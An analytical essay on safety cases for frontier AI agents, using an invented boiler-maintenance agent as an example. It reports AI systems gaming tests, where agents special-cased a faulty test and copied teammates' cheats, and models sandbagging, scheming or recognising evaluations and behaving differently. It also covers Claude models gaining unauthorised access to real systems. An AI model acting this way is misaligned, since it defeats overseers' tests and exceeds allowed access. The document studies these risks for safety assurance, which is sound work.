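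A record of 1,000 failure-free winter situations supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 summer situations about as well as 120 failure-free summer situations would. Further winter driving adds less and less support. This is modest, given that the change from winter to summer should make driving easier, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Their figures also depend on the two levels of confidence, which a company seeking approval would have reason to overstate. An independent assessor could check those levels against past updates by counting how many that engineers expected to be harmless made something worse.

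### Which evidence does the change affect?

A single figure for the whole car doesn't show which claims an update affects. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of how closely simulations match real driving, recommends working out which evidence a change affects, instead of keeping all of it or starting again. If a manufacturer replaces a camera, the brake tests are still valid, but simulations of how the car detects a pedestrian at dusk may not be, and engineers would have to check them against the new camera.

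With a well-kept safety case, engineers can start with the part they have changed and follow the arrows up to every claim that depends on it. They can still miss something, as the signalling supplier did in its analysis of differences on the Cambrian lines.

Changes in a system's surroundings are harder to catch than software updates, which have version numbers. A city can redesign its junctions without telling the company whose cars drive through them. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that statistics on the average difference between old and new conditions can also mislead, since a large shift may not affect safety and a small one may be deadly.

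Retraining is the hardest kind of update to analyse because it can alter a neural network's response to almost any scene, including scenes unrelated to the new data. An engineer who edits one rule in a conventional program can often trace what depends on it. After retraining, the company has a much weaker basis for saying which old tests still apply, so it has to repeat more of them.

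## What would a safety case for a frontier AI agent have to show?

The developer of a frontier AI model faces the retraining problem before the first release. The model's abilities emerge from training, and the developer finds out afterwards what they are. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with aircraft and railways, where engineers work from a specification and can check the finished system against it.

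### The proposals of 2024

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) borrowed the safety case from British industry and narrowed it to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer would describe the system and its setting, list the outcomes the system must not cause, and justify any assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. The developer would then divide the system into parts and argue that no part is likely to cause a catastrophe, alone or together with the others. The conclusion would hold for a fixed period, after which the developer would need a new assessment.

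*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how companies and regulators could use safety cases. It sketches one for a model that anyone can use online. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million a year. The safety case allows for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond that, it expires and the developer must write a new one.

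No operating record could support such a number, because it would take 30 million years without a catastrophe, by the formula for failure-free miles in the previous section. The argument therefore has to rest on what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what surrounds it.

### Could not, or would not

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments by what prevents the harm. An *inability argument* is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A *control argument* is that safeguards outside the model would stop the harm. However, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that every system the institute tested was open to some form of bypass. A *trustworthiness argument* is that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't. For AI too complex for people to assess,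 Clymer and colleagues' last resort is to rely on AI advisers already shown to be trustworthy.

Inability is the easiest of these to test, because the developer can check whether the model fails at a task. Trustworthiness is harder. If one request in a million makes a model behave dangerously, a developer who tries 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of never seeing it, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million requests daily. Users may also put far more effort into misusing the model than the testers did. The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model behaves well only while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave, and Clymer and colleagues thought that doing so would probably take fundamental advances in research.

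### The cyberattack template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument in detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Their template connects a broad claim about cyberattacks to test scores step by step, and gives reasons for doubt at each step.

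| Step | Claim | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | The model poses no unacceptable risk, from familiar kinds of attack or from new ones | A new kind of attack could do its damage before anyone responds |
| Routes to harm | It cannot raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure | Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may not know of them |
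| Test tasks | It scores below the apprentice's level on two sets of hacking exercises | The developer has a commercial reason to choose exercises that the model does badly on |
| Results | The scores reflect the best that the model can do | The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have held back |

The template saves work by testing the easiest routes to harm. If a model can't help a beginner with a basic attack, it probably can't help a government with a sophisticated one. The tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so a program can mark the answers. The developer also needs people of known skill to attempt the challenges, to learn what score would be worrying. Goemans and colleagues admit that volunteers in an experiment may lack a real attacker's motivation.

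A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers have tried to get a high one. They should give the model tools, improve its instructions over many rounds and train it on examples of the task. Deliberate underperformance by the model, known as *sandbagging*, would defeat the argument more completely. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

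The template is weakest on new kinds of attack. The developer can't test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so it instead provides plans for monitoring, for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument connecting the two. This is a real gap, because an emergency plan is evidence that the developer would respond to an attack, not that the model can't contribute to one.

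### What models can no longer fail at

When Goemans and colleagues wrote, developers relied mostly on inability arguments, stated or implied. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicted that these arguments would fail once systems were advanced enough, and by late 2026 many of them had.

Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each new model, reporting its test results. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes its cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. Anthropic also judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports no sign that the model can develop novel ways of attacking computers,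 and finds it far from able to replace the company's researchers.

These are still inability claims, but about much harder tasks than the one in the template. A company that once argued its model couldn't help a beginner now argues it couldn't replace an expert. Anthropic's way of selling its models shows the same change. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos. An inability argument doesn't depend on safeguards, so it would apply equally to both. Anthropic treats them differently because the underlying model is capable enough to need the safeguards.

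The claim that models cannot fully automate AI research holds for now. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It also judged the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers testers can verify. An inability argument that depends on a model staying below a capability threshold needs frequent checking when each release comes closer to that threshold.

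### An inability argument about a real model

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that addressed *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as good as the most capable people at acting unnoticed. In tests, Gemini did not show this combination of abilities.

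*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this safety case by six outsiders, including Robin Bloomfield, one of the developers of Assurance 2.0. The review took about four person-months. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for stating its argument so openly, but found that it had not defined "severe harm" or specified which tools and safeguards counted as part of the system. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a small research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

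The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that involved no unusual stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. These were accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming model could do the same. But they undermine the assumption that only exceptional stealth can get past ordinary oversight, because in each case one bad change caused severe harm.

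The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities in Google DeepMind's test situations, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use, which is the claim a release decision depends on.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined whether a customer could reuse Google DeepMind's safety argument. Their example was an imaginary robot maker that wanted a Gemini-based agent to write its software. Google DeepMind had assumed its own oversight arrangements, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times what the robot maker would accept. Of the 18 defeaters that Barrett and colleagues listed, 11 concerned the inability argument, which they recommended dropping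 from future versions. Because most of the evidence did not exist yet, they changed the robot maker's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the safety case.

### An agent that maintains boiler software

A simpler, invented example shows the weak points in a safety case. A company that makes internet-connected controllers for the boilers in 50,000 homes wants an AI agent to read fault reports, fix the software and release the updates.

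The top claim, modelled on the robot maker's, is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death or serious injury through the controllers over the next three months. "The agent" means one version of the model with a fixed set of tools and permissions. The company divides the 1 in 10,000 among three causes of harm and adds a claim about the boiler.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
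|---|---|---|
| Outsiders do not cause harm through the agent (allowance: 1 in 20,000) | Report by hired testers who tried to mislead the agent with false fault reports | The testers stop after a month, but attackers don't |
| The agent's mistakes do not cause harm (1 in 40,000) | Trial in which the agent repaired 3,000 old faults and engineers found no dangerous repair | Next winter's faults may be of a new kind |
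| The agent does not cause harm on purpose (1 in 40,000) | The model developer's tests of its behaviour | The model may have recognised the tests, and none of them involved a boiler company |
| No update can make a boiler overheat dangerously (supports all three) | Certificates for a pressure valve and a temperature cut-out that software cannot override | An update could still turn the heating off in January |

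The company would also have to argue that its own safeguards around the agent work. It cannot argue that the agent lacks the ability to do harm, because it is buying the agent for its skill, and an agent that can repair a subtle fault can probably also introduce one. The outside reviewers of the Gemini safety case similarly pointed out that developers are working to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes a model safe, because customers want them.

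By the earlier formula, the trial of 3,000 repairs shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than one repair in 1,000 is dangerous. If the agent releases 100 updates in three months, the chance of at least one dangerous update could still be almost 1 in 10. To reduce that chance to 1 in 40,000, the rest of the system must stop all but about one in 4,000 dangerous updates.

The valve and the cut-out together might be that reliable against overheating. They are ordinary engineering, independent of the software, and they provide the strongest evidence in the table. But they don't protect an elderly customer whose heating fails on a freezing night, and one bad update could turn off the heating in all 50,000 homes at once. If the company's hazard study considered only overheating, its safety case leaves out loss of heating, which is the same kind of gap as in the safety case for the train door.

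No accepted method derives a figure like 1 in 40,000 for deliberate harm from tests of a model's behaviour. The figure is an allowance, and the evidence doesn't show that the agent meets it. The overall target also needs a justification, and Barrett and colleagues admitted they lacked one for the robot maker's target.

Some of the evidence may also come from the agent itself. If the agent writes the tests for its own repairs, passing those tests proves little until someone else has checked them. Barrett and colleagues would give no weight to anything the agent writes unless the company confirms it independently.

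The boiler company can't fill most of these gaps alone, because it did not train the model. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component, stating the conditions under which its claims hold. Railway suppliers already do this for signalling equipment. A safety case that the model is trustworthy in any setting would be the most useful to a customer, but Barrett and colleagues knew of none.

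### What the companies publish

Leading developers have *safety frameworks*, which set out how they will manage serious risks from all their models. According to Buhl and colleagues, to turn compliance with a framework into a safety case, a developer would have to show that a particular system meets the framework's rules and why meeting them makes the risk acceptable.

Early versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work and rules for "Risk Reports", in which Anthropic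 assesses how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their abilities and the protections around them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. Its assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. One, an inability claim, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, about trustworthiness, is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this second claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models and tests of the resulting models. It also claims to have considered enough threats, which the train door's engineers failed to do, and lists the report's limitations.

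This differs from a safety case in its conclusion. Anthropic rates the risk across several models, in its own use and its customers', as "low". A safety case would also argue that a low risk is acceptable for a stated use. To meet the ALARP test, the company would then have to justify not reducing the risk further.

Outsiders check some of this work. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. METR's study of Mythos 5.2 covered only AI research. METR was not paid, and it wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. This arrangement made METR less independent than a nuclear inspector, but more independent than a company reviewing itself.

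Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. The outside reviewers noted that the framework leaves out combinations of these risks, such as a criminal using a model that has hidden aims of its own. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used its scheming safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. That safety case is the clearest public example of the method, but a regulator would need to know whether any decision depended on it.

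OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, which an internal advisory group reviews. OpenAI also publishes system cards and research on reducing risk. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method it worked on with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception. In the two organisations' tests, the method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues regard this work as an implicit argument about risk. To make the argument explicit, OpenAI would have to say why the remaining scheming is acceptable, and for which uses.

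All three companies publish material that belongs in a safety case, but a customer such as the boiler company would have to write most of its own.

### When the model suspects a test

Much of this evidence comes from tests of a model's behaviour, which are informative only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. Unlike a railway signalling computer, a frontier AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, so it may behave differently in use.

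Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, noticed when it was being tested. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript for signs of this. In 43% of them, the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. Among earlier models, the figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

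A rough calculation shows how the value of a clean test record depends on how many of the tests the model recognises. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. If it would misbehave in one real situation in 100 and couldn't recognise tests, the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 23,000, so the record would be strong evidence against that rate of misbehaviour. Now suppose the model recognises 43% of the tests, chosen at random, and always behaves well in those. The other 570 tests still count, and the chance of a clean record is about 1 in 300, so the evidence remains good. If the model recognises every test, it is certain to produce a clean record, which is therefore no evidence of how it behaves in real situations.

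The model is unlikely to recognise tests at random, though. A test that offers it a chance to do serious harm may look more contrived than one that asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. If the model recognises nearly all the tests of dangerous behaviour, the developer learns little about the behaviour that matters most, even if the model recognises only a modest share of tests overall. Developers therefore need to report how often the model suspects it is being tested in each kind of test, and how its behaviour differs when it has no suspicion.

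A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test, partly because the consequences may be real.

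These incidents also count against any claim that the models could not break into real systems. They were hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was found only in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The reliability of a statement that no incidents have occurred depends on the search behind it. After disclosing the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

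### Starting before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues complain that this work starts at release, which is true of most of the examples so far. The cyberattack template and the Gemini safety case both begin with a finished model. As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument about two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the developer gives evidence from development, release and the period afterwards.

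For weapons, the developer would first recognise that the model learns dangerous facts from its training text, which is too large to clean completely. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add another method because that training is imperfect, and record who accepts the remaining risk. The record would include side effects, such as the tendency of some training methods to make a model flatter its users. Feakins and colleagues also oppose writing a separate safety case for each training stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

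An aircraft engineer can calculate what a thicker fan blade will do, while an AI developer often can't predict what a change in training data will do. If Lee and colleagues are right that developers discover a model's abilities only after training, evidence from the design stage will be weaker for AI than for engines. It is still worth having, because the developer knows what it removed from the training data and whether any part of the training rewarded deception, and tests of the finished model may not reveal either. This evidence becomes more valuable when a model can recognise tests.

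### Does arguing for safety distort judgement?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks writing safety cases would be bad for researchers' reasoning, because people who have to argue that a model is safe will start to think like advocates. He would rather they collected evidence about the risks. His objection resembles Leveson's criticism of safety cases in other industries. He also argues that if a company will continue whether or not it can make a convincing safety case, an honest description of the danger is more useful than a strained argument for safety.

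Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing a badly done one, which confirms a decision already made. Joshua Clymer, lead author on the 2024 proposal, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. He says working on safety cases made him take seriously problems that are too rare for tests to find but common enough to appear in use.

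To guard against advocacy, Clymer and colleagues had also proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", which sets out why the system might be dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues dislike the term because Haddon-Cave meant his risk case to replace the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence abandoned the risk case. Reviewers can still write an opposing argument under another name. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy and wrote three counter-arguments, including one against relying on the test results.

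These replies show that a company can guard against the bias, but it has little reason to do so when it wants to release a product. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" gives some support to Greenblatt's preference for reporting risk, since a company can publish a worse rating more easily than a failed safety case. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with the worse rating. A regulator who based licences on such reports would have to decide in advance which rating was too high.

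## Can a safety case keep up with an AI agent after release?

The boiler company's safety case covers one version of a model, with a fixed set of tools and permissions. Once the agent is in use, six kinds of change can make the case's description of it wrong. The developer that trained the model makes only some of these changes, and the *operator*, the company that runs the agent, may not notice the rest.

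| Change | Who makes it | Would the model's developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer, though the operator may choose when to switch | Yes |
| New tools or permissions | Usually the operator or user, but the developer can change a default | Partly, if the agent is the developer's own product |
| Better prompts and surrounding software | Anyone who builds on the model | Only for its own products |
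| Stored memory | The agent, as it works | Rarely |
| New uses | The user | Roughly, from usage statistics |
| Contact with other agents | Whoever connects them, perhaps several companies | Rarely |

### New models, and new software around old ones

A new model can immediately make an agent much more capable. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that one agent solved 49.0% of the problems in a software repair test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, using the same surrounding software.

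New models also arrive often. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* imply that the company released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, about one every two months. endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as released on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. An operator can keep using an old model only until it is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail.

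The software around a model, called its *harness*, determines what the model remembers, which tools it has and how it receives instructions. A better harness can raise a model's score without any change to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness on a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarises old parts of the game instead of deleting them.

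Outsiders can make such improvements too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents was promoting its own product, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, also found that the harness made a large difference. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest effort setting scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning.

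A poor harness could hide a dangerous skill just as it can hide a harmless one, such as skill at puzzle games. Some evidence suggests that the problem is shrinking. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that on coding tests the gain from a complex harness generally falls as models get stronger. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that with stronger models a plain harness caught up with a specialised one at machine-learning engineering. But Astra, a very strong model, still gained 36 points. Anyone making an inability argument therefore needs to name the harness behind the low score and leave a margin for better ones. A regulator can't tell from puzzle and coding scores how large that margin should be for a skill such as breaking into computers.

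### Tools, permissions and memory

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Some only read or analyse information, while others act, for example by editing files, sending emails or moving money. Tools that act rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and payment tools were growing fast. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents called each tool. Anyone can publish a tool, and by February 2026 AI had helped write 62% of new tool packages.

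Users also loosen the permissions they start with. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point bypassed these checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In August the company changed the default on several plans, so that an automatic check now approves or blocks each action instead of the user. In Anthropic's tests, the automatic check caught more dangerous commands than people did, so the change may well be an improvement. But a safety case that relied on human approval would now describe a safeguard that most new sessions on those plans don't have.

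The work an agent does can also change without anyone having to install anything. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of the typical task, based on what freelance jobs pay, rose by about 25% over those seven months.

Changes caused by an agent's memory are harder to notice. Some agents save notes on past tasks and consult them later, so their behaviour can drift while the model stays the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. On one web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o. It rose with all seven models they tried. When the researchers replaced the notes with other text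 of the same length, the rates fell almost to where they had started, so the content of the notes caused most of the increase. The notes explained how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Adding examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a bigger effect in a coding agent, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A test of ability might not reveal any of this. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), an agent solved 65.8% of puzzle levels whether or not it kept its memory. The studies used different agents and tests, but together they suggest that an operator who retests only an agent's ability could miss a decline in its safety.

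### Cheating that spreads between agents

A safety case usually rests on tests of one agent working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents see each other's work. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, including one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code that recognised their inputs. An agent that couldn't finish the task was supposed to stop and explain why. It could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates'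 code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat after review by an AI, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Many software companies have a rule like this, and an agent's behaviour in a laboratory may depend on whether the testers happened to mention it.

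The effect of seeing a single accepted cheat in the record differed greatly between models. It raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where the record contained an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer's good result with one version may not carry over to another.

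Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating can also start unprompted among agents working together. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the theorem trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof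 to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. Anderson concludes more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

If the boiler company runs ten repair agents that share a log of past fixes, it should test all ten together, with a bad fix planted in the log. Catching bad fixes may not be enough, since a third of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had almost always rejected. Deleting rejected fixes from the log might work better, though Vaid did not test this.

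### How a dynamic safety case works

Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to maintain the argument in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). As Lee and colleagues describe it, a dynamic safety case ties claims to measurements from the system in use, called *safety performance indicators*, and software helps people revise the argument when the measurements change. For the boiler agent, it might work like this:

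1. The company takes a claim, such as "the agent's mistakes do not cause harm".
2. It chooses an indicator that should move if the claim becomes false. One is the number of software updates that engineers have to reverse.
3. It sets a threshold before release. Suppose engineers expect to reverse one update in 100, and the agent releases 100 updates a quarter. The company sets the threshold at four reversals.
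4. Software counts the reversals. At the fourth, it flags the claim and every claim above it that depends on it.
5. Engineers find the cause. They then repair the agent, restrict it or withdraw the claim, and record the decision.

If nothing has changed, the number of reversals will reach the threshold of four by chance in about 2% of quarters. But if a new model makes bad updates four times as common, there is only a 57% chance of reaching the threshold within a quarter, and by then the developer may have released another model. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but raise more false alarms.

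This method works less well for rare disasters, because the first sign may be the disaster itself. For those, the company can monitor the conditions that the safety case assumes. Its software can check every hour which model the agent runs on, which tools and permissions it has, how many notes it has saved and which other agents it exchanges messages with. Any unapproved change crosses the threshold. These checks would catch most of the changes in the first table before they hurt anyone, but would miss a familiar tool being used in a new way. They also depend on the operator's records, because the developer sees little of this information.

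The company should compare each new version with the one that the regulator approved, not only with the version before it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a 1% loss of safety in each generation adds up to about 40% after 50 generations. This figure is calculated, not measured. All 50 generations could pass a check that compared each one only with the last and allowed a 2% loss.

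### A new model and access to payments

Suppose the boiler company moves its agent to a new model and also lets the agent pay for spare parts and refund customers. The original safety case had four main claims.

| Claim | With the new model | With access to payments |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders do not cause harm through the agent | Unsupported until testers repeat their attacks | Unsupported: nobody tested false invoices, and thieves now have a reason to try |
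| The agent's mistakes do not cause harm | Unsupported until the agent repeats the trial of 3,000 old faults | Stands for software repairs, but the trial included no purchases |
| The agent does not cause harm on purpose | Unsupported until the developer supplies new tests | Weaker: the agent can now act through anyone it can pay |
| No update can make a boiler overheat dangerously | Stands, because the valve and cut-out don't depend on the model | Stands only if a person chooses the replacement valves |

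Only one of the four claims still holds with the new model. The company can repeat the trial quickly because it has kept the old faults, but only the developer can provide the evidence about deliberate harm.

Access to payments undermines less of the old evidence but requires more changes to the argument. The top claim was about deaths and injuries, so it would remain true even if the agent emptied the company's bank account. The company needs a new claim about financial loss, with its own hazard study. It also has to re-examine the strongest claim in the original case, that software could not override the pressure valve, because an agent that buys spare parts could order the wrong valve and an engineer might fit it. A dynamic safety case would flag the new permission, but someone would still have to recognise that it could affect the valve.

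### Three million tasks without a failure

To show with 95% confidence that an agent seriously fails in fewer than one task in a million, a developer needs about three million representative tasks without a serious failure, by the formula for failure-free trials. At 100 updates a quarter, the boiler agent would take 7,500 years to complete that many.

A busier agent might complete the record in time. A new Opus comes out about every 57 days, so an operator who always used the latest one would have to run about 53,000 tasks a day to finish before the next release. An operator who kept one model for a year would need about 8,200 tasks a day, but might complete the record just as the developer retired the model. Every task would also need a check good enough to detect a serious failure.

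A large developer could collect three million tasks in hours by counting those of all its customers. But most of those tasks would have nothing to do with boilers, the customers would use different tools, harnesses and permissions, and the developer often wouldn't learn what happened afterwards. The operator runs the agent in the relevant setting, but on too few tasks.

Some of the old model's safety record could count as evidence for the new one, as with driverless cars, but after retraining, engineers have weak grounds for believing the new model is no worse. For rare, severe failures, the safety case has to rely mainly on limits outside the model, such as a boiler's safety valve or a bank's cap on daily payments.

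### Approving a change that nobody can describe

A change plan like those the FDA approves for medical devices would, for an AI agent, have to cover models that don't exist yet.

The best argument for such a plan is that the regulator can approve the tests and limits without knowing the model. The boiler company might get permission to adopt any new model that repeats the 3,000 repairs without making a dangerous one, resists the testers' attacks and keeps the same tools. The new model would start in 500 homes, and the valve would protect customers whatever the model could do. Refusing all such plans could also be dangerous. If a developer gives 60 days' notice and the regulator takes six months to examine the replacement, the operator may have to choose between an unapproved agent and none.

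Progress is also fairly predictable on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of capability, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a regulator knew the level at which a model became dangerous, a limit set 7 points below it would allow for about six months of progress. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes similar reasoning at Google DeepMind. If a model stays below an "alert threshold", the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level.

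However, AI capabilities sometimes improve faster than the average rate suggests. Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points in the three months between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, compared with the 3.5 expected from the trend. Single skills can jump much further. On ARC-AGI-3's official set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to solve its games, but with the better harness, Astra needed fewer than the typical human player on 96% of levels. If a test's designers can misjudge how the next models will do on it, a boiler company and its regulator are unlikely to predict a new model's abilities any better.

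New abilities are also the ones an agreed set of tests is most likely to miss. Testing a new model on the 3,000 old faults would show whether it repairs boilers as well as the last one, but not whether it had learned to get round the company's access controls. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than at work. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted it to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A change plan needs a similar statement, so that permission lapses when anyone finds a relevant ability the plan did not consider, even if the model passed every test.

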